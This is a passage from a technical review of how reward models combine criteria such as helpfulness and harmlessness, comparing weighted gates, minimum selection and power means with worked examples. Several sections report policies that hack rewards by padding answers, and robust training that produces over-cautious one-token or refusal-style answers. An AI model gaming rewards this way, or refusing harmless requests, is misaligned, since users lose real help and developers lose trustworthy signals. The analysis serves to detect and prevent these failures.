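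The case for a balanced response is stronger when it scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.75 for harmlessness. No weights select this response either, because an equally helpful mixture of A and B has an average harmlessness of 0.757. But each user gets only one answer, and under that mixture 29 per cent of users get the dangerous one.

A team can check whether this matters in practice by sweeping over the weights on a set of validation prompts and counting the prompts where no weighting selects the candidate with the highest minimum score. People can then compare that candidate with the ones the weighted sum does select. If they usually prefer the weighted sum's candidates, there is no reason to give it up.

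### Defects that the prompt doesn't reveal

A gate like ArmoRM's works when the danger is apparent from the prompt, but a response can introduce a danger that nothing in the prompt suggests.

Suppose a user asks for a simple garlic oil recipe, and the gate returns weights of 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harmlessness. One response gives a detailed recipe and recommends keeping the oil at room temperature for a month, which can cause botulism. It scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.00 for harmlessness. Another tells the user to refrigerate the oil and use it within days, and scores 0.85 and 0.95. The combined scores are

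$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.00 = 0.90, \qquad 0.95 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.86$$

so the hazardous answer wins. With harmlessness weighted at 0.05, even the worst possible harmlessness score costs a response only 0.05. A lead of 0.10 on helpfulness is worth 0.095.

Unlike a misrouted prompt, this one is classified correctly, because the request is an ordinary cooking question. The safe answer scores higher only if the weight on harmlessness is above 0.095, so the gate would have to give harmlessness more than that on every prompt that might draw an unsafe answer.

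Sampling more responses makes the problem worse. If 5 per cent of the model's answers contain the hazard and these always outscore the safe ones, a single sample exposes one user in 20 to the hazard, while best-of-16 exposes 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent of users.

A developer can test for this failure by inserting a dangerous sentence into safe responses to innocuous prompts and checking whether any edited response scores higher than the original. Average scores on unedited responses won't reveal it. Raising the minimum weight that the gate can return helps when differences in helpfulness are small, but larger differences require a check on the response itself, such as a minimum harmlessness score.

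### Rare prompts barely change the average

If training lowers the score on 2 per cent of prompts by 0.7, the overall average falls by only

$$0.02 \times 0.7 = 0.014$$

A gain of 0.015 on every other prompt more than offsets the loss, so an optimizer that maximizes the average will accept the exchange. MAESTRO's lemma describes the same trade-off for users with unusual preferences. The loss is also hard to notice, because on a random test set of 500 prompts whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average has a standard error of 0.011.

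Rarity affects the gate's training in a similar way if the gate can't tell rare prompts from common ones. Suppose it gives drain questions the same weights as other household questions. In the ordinary pairs, the chosen response scores 0.30 higher on helpfulness and the two responses are equally harmless. In the drain pairs, annotators prefer B to A. With β = 1 in the preference loss and drain questions making up 2 per cent of the pairs, the loss is lowest when the gate gives harmlessness no weight. The gate ranks B above A only if drain questions make up more than about 24 per cent of the pairs.

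That threshold depends on β. At β = 10 it drops to about 9 per cent, because the loss gives less weight to pairs that the gate already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But the calculation assumes that annotators always agree. Contradictory labels on ordinary pairs would keep those pairs influential even at a high β.

When this failure occurs, accuracy is low on the rare slice but good overall. One remedy is to count the rare pairs more heavily. At β = 1, each drain pair would have to count about 16 times to bring B level with A. If the prompts differ enough, a better remedy is to train the gate to distinguish the two kinds of question, because rarity then slows its training but doesn't change the weights it should end up with.

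### Noisy criteria lose their weight

A criterion can also lose weight because its scores are unreliable, even if it is important. Suppose the other criteria correctly favour the chosen response by 1 point, and a noisy criterion randomly adds or subtracts 1 point. Ignoring the noisy criterion gives a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.31. Giving it a coefficient of 1 makes the margin 2 or 0 equally often, which raises the average loss to 0.41. Because the loss curve is convex, independent noise always raises the average loss, so the loss is lowest when the noisy criterion's coefficient is zero.

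*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a weighted sum of safety rules. If a rule doesn't rate the correct response higher on average, the expected gradient on its weight is close to zero, so a weight that starts near zero stays there. The full proof, in the longer version (*ENCORE*, 2025), assumes the weight starts near zero, but the convexity argument above shows that a larger weight would also shrink.

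A criterion that is pure noise should get no weight, but an important criterion that is only partly noisy is harder to weight. Suppose annotators care equally about helpfulness and harmlessness, the true leads on the two are independent and equally variable, and only the harmlessness scores contain errors. If those errors have three times the variance of the true leads, the best linear prediction of the annotators' preferences gives harmlessness 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 times the weight of helpfulness. The normalized weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. With these weights, A beats B by 0.84 to 0.66, although the annotators would choose B.

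Li and colleagues treat this loss of weight as something to imitate. They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, then measured the entropy of each rule's ratings:

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z)$$

Here p_k(z) is the share of responses that got rating z. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all the ratings are equally common. Across the ten rules, entropy had a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy at picking the response people preferred. ENCORE therefore weights each rule in proportion to exp(−H_k/2), with no further training.

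The table shows accuracy in per cent on RewardBench's safety tasks for each set of weights, using the same rule scores throughout. It leaves out three tasks where the methods scored within one percentage point of each other.

| Weights | Do Not Answer | Harmless questions that look unsafe | Safety overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Learned gate | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

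ENCORE's advantage over the gate came almost entirely from the Do Not Answer task. Li and colleagues also report an improvement with a second base model, but that result is doubtful because its five task scores are identical to those of a different experiment in the longer version of the paper, even though the two overall scores differ (83.1 and 87.3).

Entropy is also an imperfect sign of noise. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 has high entropy even if it ranks every pair correctly. A rule that rates every response 1 has zero entropy and would get the most weight, although it can't distinguish between responses. Li and colleagues consider constant ratings unlikely from a capable judge.

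The rule that *ENCORE* singles out for high entropy is "Non-Encouragement of Violence", which most developers would consider important. The rule's wording may be part of the reason for its high entropy. The judge has to rate whether a response condemns violence, but a good soup recipe doesn't mention violence, so the right rating is unclear. Whether the response encourages violence would be an easier question to answer consistently.

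Before accepting a low weight, a developer should therefore ask people to rate a sample on the same criterion. If people agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge or its instructions need improvement. Averaging several ratings also helps if their errors are independent. In the example above, nine such ratings would reduce the noise enough to raise the weight on harmlessness to 0.43, and B would win. Nine ratings from one judge will probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

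### Heads that don't measure what they are called

A gate can return sensible weights and still go wrong if the head called "safety" responds to something else. An informal audit, posted online in 2026 without peer review, tested ArmoRM for this problem. To pass, a head had to score the chosen response higher at least 65 per cent of the time, and the difference had to be statistically reliable.

On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, one of 19 heads passed, compared with 17 on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2. On the HH-RLHF pairs, the head labelled helpfulness matched the annotators' preferences 42.9 per cent of the time, and the head labelled safety 52.0 per cent. The auditor also built HelpSteer2 pairs that differed by at least 2 points on one rating and at most 1 on the others. On the verbosity pairs, the verbosity head was right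 95.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.0 per cent on HH-RLHF.

The auditor concluded that the poor results came mostly from the test data. When annotators choose a response for several reasons, a head's scores can differ from their choices even if it measures its own criterion correctly. The auditor also stressed that ArmoRM's combined score works well on standard benchmarks, and described the conclusions about safety as more speculative than the measurements.

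A more basic problem is that the auditor may have attached the wrong names to some of the outputs. The audit reports on heads for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is among the 19 criteria that Wang and colleagues list. Readability was the only label that passed on HH-RLHF, but ArmoRM's only readability head was trained on computer code. The safety figures are therefore unreliable until someone repeats the test. The verbosity result is more credible, because the model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, lists a verbosity head among the first five outputs, and a mislabelled head would be unlikely to get 95 per cent of verbosity pairs right. However, HelpSteer2 isn't an entirely independent test, because those five heads were trained on ratings of the same five qualities in the original HelpSteer.

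The audit also found 25 pairs of heads with correlations above 0.7, which complicates reading a gate's weights even if some of the heads' names are wrong. When two heads give nearly the same scores, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the ranking, so a low weight on safety may mean only that the gate put the weight on a similar head.

Averages over prompts can mislead as well. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, doesn't reduce ArmoRM's gate to a single direction, because the weights change with the prompt. It uses the plain mean of the 19 heads for overall analyses and examines each head separately for detailed ones. A developer who wants to know why a particular response scored well needs the weights for that prompt and the individual scores.

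The best way to test a label is the auditor's own method of building pairs that differ on one criterion. If a safety head can't rank pairs that differ only in safety, the developer should remove its label from the dashboard and retrain it before relying on its weight.

### Easy criteria that make up for a missed one

Optimization adds another problem, because training will push a policy toward whatever raises the combined score most easily. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this in training with rubrics, which are checklists that a judge marks item by item. The usual reward is the weighted share of items that a response satisfies. In medical advice, a correct decision about whether someone needs emergency care may add no more to the reward than a reminder to drink water, and the reminder is much easier to produce.

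The paper measures coverage and appropriateness, using the same judge model to score both. Coverage is the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, under checklists written for each example, the kind of score that the training raises. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians wrote and that the training never used. After training on summed criteria, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gained 5.5 points on coverage and lost 28.1 on appropriateness, and its answers became about four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

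The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A paraphrase changed the reward by about 1 point, so the effect of the deletion could hardly be told apart from that of rewording.

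Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns credit only if all its criteria hold. Each group also has a failure clause, for instance that it earns nothing if the answer delays urgent care. If the criteria hold independently with probabilities p_i, the expected reward rises with p_i at the rate

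$$\frac{W_g}{W} \prod_{j \in g,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

where W_g is the total weight of the group and W that of the whole checklist.

Suppose a policy is scored on nine equally weighted criteria. It makes the correct emergency decision, one of the nine, 10 per cent of the time, and it includes each of two routine reminders 90 per cent of the time. Under a sum, the expected score rises with the probability of meeting each criterion at a rate of 1/9, or 0.11. If these three criteria are grouped so that they earn credit only when all are met, the rate becomes 0.33 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the decision and 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.03 for either reminder. Grouping therefore moves most of the incentive to the emergency decision, which the policy usually gets wrong.

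With yes-or-no verdicts, requiring every criterion to hold is the same as taking the minimum of the verdicts. ProRubric therefore applies worst-case selection within each group and averages across groups. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
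| Sum, with answers 42 per cent shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that the summing itself caused part of the damage. It is weaker evidence for taking the minimum, because a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did partial credit within groups. None of these versions rewards any criterion separately.

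When all the criteria were in one group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets, so GRPO had nothing to learn from those sets.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds its groups together, and its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Fine-tuning on the example responses released with the training data, with no reward, did better on appropriateness, raising it to 66.3, and scored 35.1 on HealthBench compared with ProRubric's 34.7. But it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points. A developer with good example responses should test this simpler method as a baseline before designing a more elaborate reward.

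The effect also varies by subject. In a separate comparison, training on summed criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. All these figures come from a judge model. Two judges working without a rubric both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66 and 94 per cent of comparisons, but they disagreed sharply about science.

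The edits are an easy way to test any weighted sum. If naming a topic raises the reward more than removing the key advice lowers it, the criteria need regrouping. During training, the warning sign is that the reward rises while scores fall on criteria left out of it. Checks should start early, because appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

### Do mixture-of-experts reward models resist reward hacking?

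A policy can exploit a reward spread over several experts even if most of them are accurate. The router can send a particular kind of text mainly to one or two experts, and if one of them overrates that text, the policy can learn to write more of it.

*UMM-RM* tests this with experts that are layers inside one reward model, where a router chooses experts separately for each word or word fragment. Each layer of the model has eight experts. One is always active with a fixed weight, and the router divides the remaining weight among a few of the other seven. After training, the method averages the experts' parameters, weighted by their typical routing weights, into a single ordinary layer and discards the router.

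A rough calculation shows why averaging could help. Suppose the shared expert has half the weight and one of the seven other experts overrates a text by 4 points. If the router splits the remaining half between that expert and one other, the score rises by 0.25 × 4 = 1 point. If merging gives all seven equal shares of that half, the score rises by about 0.07 × 4 = 0.29 points. Real layers are non-linear, so these figures are only a guide.

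The researchers trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps without a drift penalty, and used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. With an ordinary reward model based on TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), the training reward kept rising, while the larger model's score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, both scores mostly rose, with a small decline late in training. The unmerged mixture, with four or six active experts, led to lower scores from the larger model than the merged one did. The researchers conclude that a sparse mixture alone doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking.

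Accuracy on preference pairs would not have predicted which model held up better in training. With four active experts, the unmerged model averaged 57.4 per cent over three tests and the merged model averaged 57.3 per cent.

The merged model also did better on the larger model's score than ensembles of four separately trained reward models, whether training used the ensemble's mean or its minimum. Results were less clear when GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, compared the policies' answers. With four active experts, the merged model's policy won 11.8 per cent of comparisons against the mean ensemble's policy, lost 17.1 per cent and tied the rest, but it won 27.0 per cent and lost 9.7 per cent against the minimum ensemble's. With six active experts, it won more often than it lost against both.

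These reward models were small and not very accurate, and their experts didn't represent named criteria, so the results don't show how a policy would exploit a gate like ArmoRM's. They are still a reason to test any mixture by training a policy against it while a separate reward model or human raters score the responses at regular intervals. The checkpoint to keep is one from before those scores start to fall.

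## When worst-case selection goes wrong

Selecting by the minimum can give one criterion too much influence, because the criterion with the lowest score alone decides the ranking. That criterion may be irrelevant to the prompt, impossible to satisfy, or misread by the judge. A weighted average can fail in the opposite way, by giving an important criterion almost no influence.

### Irrelevant criteria

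Suppose a user asks a two-part arithmetic question, and the developer scores responses for correctness and warmth. One response answers both parts correctly in a few words. Another is friendly and padded but gets only one part right.

| Response | Correctness | Warmth | Equal average | Gate (0.9, 0.1) | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, correct | 0.95 | 0.10 | **0.525** | **0.865** | 0.10 |
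| Padded, half right | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.445 | **0.40** |

A weighted average with any fixed weight above 0.375 on correctness selects the correct answer. Selecting by minimum score picks the padded answer instead, and would even rank a response that scored 0.11 on both criteria above the correct one. If the developer builds DPO pairs by minimum score, the policy learns to pad its arithmetic.

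A developer can detect the problem by counting how often each criterion scores lowest on each type of prompt. If warmth is usually lowest for arithmetic, and people still prefer the responses that the minimum rejects, warmth doesn't belong in the minimum for those prompts. Adding more than 0.35 to every warmth score would fix this example, but it would also let through cold responses to someone who has just lost a job. Dropping warmth only for arithmetic requires a rule that depends on the prompt.

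### Criteria that no response can satisfy

If a user asks a model without internet access for today's weather, every response might score between 0.02 and 0.05 for being up to date. Worst-case selection then ranks the responses by those trivial differences, however much the responses differ in honesty or usefulness.

One remedy is to measure how far each score falls short of what a specialist, a model trained for that criterion alone, can achieve. The rule selects the response whose largest shortfall is smallest, which corrects for criteria that are hard to satisfy. Suppose specialists reach 0.95 for correctness and only 0.40 for warmth on the arithmetic question. The terse response falls short by 0 on correctness and 0.30 on warmth, and the padded one by 0.50 and 0, so the terse response wins. But if the warmth specialist reached 0.90, the terse response would fall short by 0.80 on warmth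 and lose again, because the remedy does not correct for a criterion that is irrelevant to the question.

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, apply this idea to DPO training on several tasks, each with its own dataset of preference pairs. They first train a specialist on each dataset and record its loss on every pair. They then train one general model, with parameters θ, to solve

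$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z \in D_i} \max\{L(\theta, z) - L(\theta_i, z),\, 0\}$$

where L is the DPO loss, D_i is the dataset for task i and θ_i is its specialist. The difference inside the braces is the excess loss. Suppose one task has noisy labels, so that both the general model and the specialist have a loss of 0.60, while on another task the general model has a loss of 0.40 and the specialist 0.20. Minimizing the largest raw loss would keep working on the first task, where no progress is possible. The excess losses are 0 and 0.20, so this method works on the second.

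The inner maximum stops training on any pair where the general model already matches the specialist. It also prevents an especially low loss on one pair from offsetting a high loss on another.

In the largest experiment, Corrado's group trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on chat, coding and safety data and tested it on five benchmarks. They tried two versions of the method, one that changes each task's weight in the loss and one that changes how often each task's data is sampled. The last column gives the largest shortfall from the relevant specialist, in percentage points, calculated from their benchmark scores.

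| Training method | Average score (%) | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| All data pooled | 50.95 | 4.81 |
| Equal sampling from each task | 44.96 | 24.46 |
| Specialists' parameters averaged | 51.50 | 3.77 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 54.38 | 4.09 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 53.18 | 3.66 |

The paper's main reported improvement, 9.42 points, is the lead of AutoMixAlign's reweighting version over equal sampling, which did very badly on coding. The same version beat pooled data by 3.43 points. In another experiment, with only helpfulness and safety, the better version beat equal sampling by just 0.60 points. AutoMixAlign had the highest averages, but averaging the specialists' parameters did about as well on the largest shortfall, which is closer than the average to what AutoMixAlign tries to minimize.

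In further tests, removing clipping lowered the average score by about 1.8 points in both versions. Without clipping, the general model's loss passed the coding specialist's within half an epoch, and the general model's score on one coding benchmark fell below the untrained model's. The evidence for adapting the weights during training is mixed. Fixing them at their averages from an earlier run lowered the reweighting version's score by only 0.29 points but the resampling version's by 2.48.

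AutoMixAlign needs about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO because it trains the specialists too. It also depends on their quality, since a weak safety specialist sets a low target and clipping stops the general model from improving beyond it. Using shortfalls doesn't guarantee a sensible policy either. Lu and Jiang's Tchebycheff runs ended in one-token responses.

### Noise pulls the minimum down

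Judges make errors, and the lowest of several scores is likely to be one that came out too low. Suppose a response deserves the same score on every criterion, and the errors are independent and normal with the same standard deviation. Its lowest score is then expected to fall below the true score by 0.56 standard deviations with two criteria, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. If the standard deviation is 0.10, a response that deserves 0.70 on all ten criteria has an expected lowest score of about 0.55, while its expected average is still 0.70.

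Scoring errors wouldn't affect the ranking if they lowered every response's expected minimum by the same amount, but they lower it most for balanced responses, because any of their scores could come out lowest. In the drain example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 lower C's expected minimum from 0.65 to 0.598 and B's only from 0.60 to 0.599, so C loses its advantage over B.

A learned average tends to give a noisy criterion less weight, but taking the minimum can give it more influence. If two criteria have the same true score, each is lowest half the time, however noisy its judge. With three such criteria, a judge whose errors are four times as large as the others' gives the lowest score about 45 per cent of the time. With ten, it does so about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for each of the other nine.

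A developer can score the same responses twice and check how often the lowest-scoring criterion changes. If it changes often, averaging several ratings of each criterion before taking the minimum helps, and four independent ratings halve the bias. Taking the lowest rating within each criterion, as one might to guard against reward hacking, makes the bias worse. The bias is smaller when errors affect all criteria alike, by about 30 per cent if the errors on different criteria have a correlation of 0.5.

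### Duplicated criteria

One clear advantage of the minimum over averaging is that counting a criterion twice doesn't change it. If a developer accidentally includes helpfulness twice in the drain example, the equal average rises to 0.767 for A and falls to 0.70 for B, so averaging selects A, the dangerous answer. The minimum still selects C. Such duplication is easy to overlook, since ArmoRM has two heads for helpfulness alone.

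This protection applies only to exact copies. If a second judge scores helpfulness with its own independent errors, the minimum includes another noisy score, which makes the test for helpfulness stricter than the test for harmlessness.

### Ties between unequal responses

A response that scores 0.40 on both criteria has the same minimum as A, although A is equally safe and far more helpful. If the developer breaks ties at random, the worse response is chosen half the time. Ties are common with coarse scales. If a judge scores each criterion in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the scores are independent and equally likely to take any of the five values, two responses have the same minimum 26 per cent of the time with two criteria and 52 per cent with five.

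A second, tie-breaking key solves this, such as the total score that MINT uses. Another option is leximin, which compares the lowest scores, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. With three criteria, the two methods can pick different responses. If the scores are (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.7), the first response has the higher total, but the second wins under leximin because its second-lowest score is higher. Both methods break a tie in favour of a response that is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

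*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives a single formula for a leximin-type score:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha^i u_{(i)}$$

If u₍₁₎ is the lowest score and α is small, each later score matters much less than the one before it. But α can affect the choice even when the lowest scores aren't tied. In the drain example, C leads B by 0.05 on the lowest score and trails by 0.24 on the other, so C wins only if α is below about 0.21. A developer who wants later scores only to break ties should compare the scores in order, from lowest to highest, instead of using the formula.

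### One training signal at a time

Even without ties, the minimum rewards progress on only one criterion at a time. A's reward stays at 0.40 whether the policy makes A more helpful or lets its helpfulness drop from 0.95 to 0.41. Only the drift penalty discourages the drop. The warning sign during training is a steady minimum while the other scores fall.

The method of Chakraborty and colleagues has a similar limitation at the population level, because each update serves only the group that is currently worst off. Concentrating the weights can also waste computation. If AutoMixAlign's reweighting version puts all its weight on one of three tasks, it still processes equal numbers of examples from all three, and two thirds of them contribute nothing to the update.

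Corrado and colleagues compared reweighting with resampling on 10,000 safety pairs and ten copies of a set of 250 coding pairs, treating each copy as a separate task. With reweighting, only one training example in eleven came from the safety data, and the share of non-toxic responses never exceeded 90 per cent. Resampling drew more heavily on the safety data, and the share of non-toxic responses quickly approached 100 per cent. Resampling also guarantees every task a small share of the samples by mixing its chosen sampling probabilities with equal ones.

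A smooth minimum spreads the signal by weighting each criterion in proportion to exp(−r_k/τ). At τ = 0.05, C's two criteria get weights of 0.55 and 0.45, while helpfulness gets more than 99 per cent of the weight for B. The corresponding score is

$$-\tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-r_k/\tau}\Big)$$

It still selects C at τ = 0.05, by 0.655 to 0.635, but at τ = 0.1 it selects B. So a developer has to choose τ by checking both which responses people prefer and how smoothly training runs.

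### When the worst-off are people

When the criteria are qualities of a response, the same user loses on one and gains on another, but when they represent groups of users, different people gain and lose. For example, 90 per cent of users might belong to a majority and 10 per cent to a minority.

| Policy | Majority | Minority | Average per user | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.860** | 0.50 |
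| Q | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.592 | **0.52** |

The minimum selects Q, although the majority's total loss is 135 times the minority's total gain. Utilitarians would object that every user should count equally. Someone equally likely to be any of these users would expect a much better result under P. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify summing users' utilities, and that a reward model should therefore represent that sum.

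The egalitarian case for worst-case selection is stronger when averaging gives the majority a small gain at the expense of a large loss to the minority. Suppose 90% of users are in the majority, and one policy scores 0.90 for them and 0.10 for the minority, while another scores 0.85 and 0.50. Averaging selects the first policy, by 0.820 to 0.815, although it is only slightly better for most users and nearly useless to the rest. The minority gets nothing in return, and may bear this loss on every prompt merely because the group is small. Maximizing the score of the worst-off group selects the second policy instead.

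Prioritarianism lies between averaging and worst-case selection. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as maximizing a weighted sum in which the worst-off group's utility counts more, by a factor k. If the groups are also weighted by size, this sum favors the fairer policy in the second example for any k above 1.125, but favors Q in the first only for k above 135. A developer could therefore make the reasonable choice in both examples by setting k to 2. The pure minimum is extreme by comparison, since it selects Q however much the majority loses, as long as the majority remains better off than the minority.

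A group's low score may also mean that its wishes are hard to satisfy, not that the policy neglects it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves welfare guarantees relative to the best fixed mix of responses for each group. In the first example, suppose the best achievable score is 0.92 for the majority and 0.55 for the minority. The largest shortfall from these scores is 0.05 under P and 0.32 under Q, so P is better by this measure. If the minority could reach 0.95, its shortfall under P would be 0.45, and Q would be better, with a largest shortfall of 0.43. The same paper describes an earlier method that gives the policy a group label. This can avoid much of the conflict when users are willing to state what they want, because the policy can then give different groups different answers.

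In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments on three pairs of groups, using the minimum over groups left the majority's win rate at most 1.05 points below that of the best policy trained on a single reward. But with only 50 test prompts, they could easily have missed a larger loss. Before adopting the minimum, a developer should report the change for each group separately, with enough prompts to measure the majority's loss.

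### Does robust training make answers bland?

A policy that must avoid doing badly on anything might learn to say very little. In the drain example, the minimum selects C, the vaguest of the three answers. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on a related kind of robust training. Its worst case is over errors in estimated preferences, which is more like taking the minimum over reward models than over criteria.

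The method starts from estimates of the probability that people prefer one response to another. An adversary can change these probabilities within a budget ρ and choose a competing policy. The method then trains a policy to maximise its win rate in the worst case, subject to the usual drift penalty. The baseline, NashMD, treats the estimated preferences as exact.

Each of 60 artificial problems had three responses and one preference so close to even that a small error could reverse it. When training and testing both used a budget of 0.2, the robust policy had a better worst-case result than NashMD on every problem. But a policy trained with too large a budget, 0.4 when the test budget was 0.05, did worse than NashMD on average and was not better on any problem.

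A larger experiment selected continuations of film reviews for 8,000 prompts, using three simulated groups of annotators. The robust policy beat NashMD under 98.6 per cent of slightly altered preferences when the training budget was 0.01, and under 93.4 per cent when it was 0.15. With large alterations, raising the budget lowered the share from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent. These figures count narrow and wide wins equally. With a stronger drift penalty, a moderate budget sometimes did slightly better than a small one.

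The most realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts. Three language models that had no part in training compared the robust policy's summaries with NashMD's on 1,000 posts. In the main experiment, the robust policy won five of six comparisons, with win rates from 57.7 to 73.2 per cent, and the sixth was a statistical tie. With a standard Bradley–Terry model as the source of preferences, it clearly won eight of twelve comparisons and lost one, with a win rate of 46.2 per cent, while the other three were too close to call. Across both experiments, the policy did better with the larger of two training budgets in seven of nine matched comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more robustness always makes answers worse.

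Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training "has not collapsed into overly conservative solutions", but their only evidence is the win rates. The judges considered accuracy, coherence, conciseness and helpfulness, but not blandness, and a summarizer has few occasions to refuse a request. In the four examples the paper prints, the robust summaries are longer than NashMD's. In one of them, however, a woman's boyfriend had suggested breaking up, and NashMD's summary wrongly said that she wanted to. The robust summary avoided the error by omitting the striking detail of a possible break-up, and two of the three judges preferred it.

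AutoMixAlign also provides little evidence that worst-case selection is over-cautious. In its three-task experiment, the model trained with the reweighting version scored 9.8 and 6.5 points higher on the two helpfulness benchmarks than the model trained on pooled data, but its share of non-toxic responses was lower, at 95.9 per cent compared with 99.9. The clearest evidence of over-caution is Lu and Jiang's one-token responses, which got full marks for conciseness.

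Whether worst-case training makes answers cautious therefore depends on which scores a policy can raise by saying less. Harmlessness is a likely one, because refusals often score well on it. A developer can test for this caution by tracking the refusal rate on harmless questions and asking people to count the specific, correct facts in each answer. If refusals rise or answers lose detail as the minimum score improves, the developer can reduce the adversary's budget, use a smoother minimum, or correct the harmlessness scores that reward empty answers.

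## Rules that combine a gate with a minimum standard

Rules that fall between taking a weighted average and taking the minimum restrict how much a strong score can make up for a weak one. Some also use the prompt to decide where that restriction applies.

### Power means

With weights w_k on the criteria, the power mean introduced earlier is

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, r_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) defines the power mean for non-negative scores and takes limits where the formula is undefined, so p = 0 gives the geometric mean. The table shows the drain example with equal weights.

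| Exponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.675 | **0.750** | 0.655 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.616 | **0.735** | 0.655 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.563 | **0.720** | 0.655 |
| −4 | 0.472 | **0.682** | 0.655 |
| −7 | 0.441 | **0.657** | 0.655 |
| −8 | 0.436 | 0.651 | **0.655** |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.400 | 0.600 | **0.650** |

C's two scores are so close that its power mean barely moves.

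The weights can also come from a gate. With weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, A still scores higher than C at p = −4 (0.668 against 0.651). At p = −5, A drops to 0.620 and C scores higher. A low enough exponent can therefore protect a criterion to which the gate gives little weight.

Power means between the average and the minimum require more of the scores than either of those rules does. Subtracting 0.2 from every score doesn't change the winner under the average or the minimum, but at p = −6, B wins 0.664 to 0.655 before the subtraction and C wins 0.455 to 0.446 after it. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) lists the exponents that satisfy standard axioms of social choice under different assumptions. Exponents between the sum and the minimum require comparable ratios, so that 0.8 means twice as good as 0.4 on every criterion, and few judges' scales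 come close to meeting this requirement.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), an early use with language models, scored draft consensus statements by each participant's predicted agreement. It combined these predictions using a one-parameter family of rules that runs from the mean to the score of the worst-off person, though its main results use the mean. *GTAlign* (2025) trained models on a Cobb–Douglas reward, which multiplies powers of the scores much as a geometric mean does. Across its tasks, this reward raised social welfare by an average of 7.2 per cent and did better than a linear combination.

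Wang and colleagues, in their work on transforming rewards, derive a similar rule from the goal that a response be both helpful and harmless. They add log-sigmoid scores, which is like multiplying the probabilities that the response is good on each criterion. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50 give 0.495, below the 0.64 from two probabilities of 0.80.

### A floor before the ranking

A floor removes every response that scores too low on a mandatory criterion, and another rule ranks the rest. In the drain example, a floor of 0.5 on harmlessness removes A. The gate with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then selects C, which scores 0.651 to B's 0.63. Any floor above 0.40 and up to 0.66 gives the same result. A floor above 0.66 and up to 0.90 leaves only B. Above 0.90 no response passes, so the developer also needs a fallback, such as sampling again or refusing.

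Floors address defects that the prompt doesn't reveal. The hazardous garlic oil recipe scored 0.00 for harmlessness, so it would fail any harmlessness floor above zero. Floors also don't require comparing scores across criteria, because each threshold applies to one scale.

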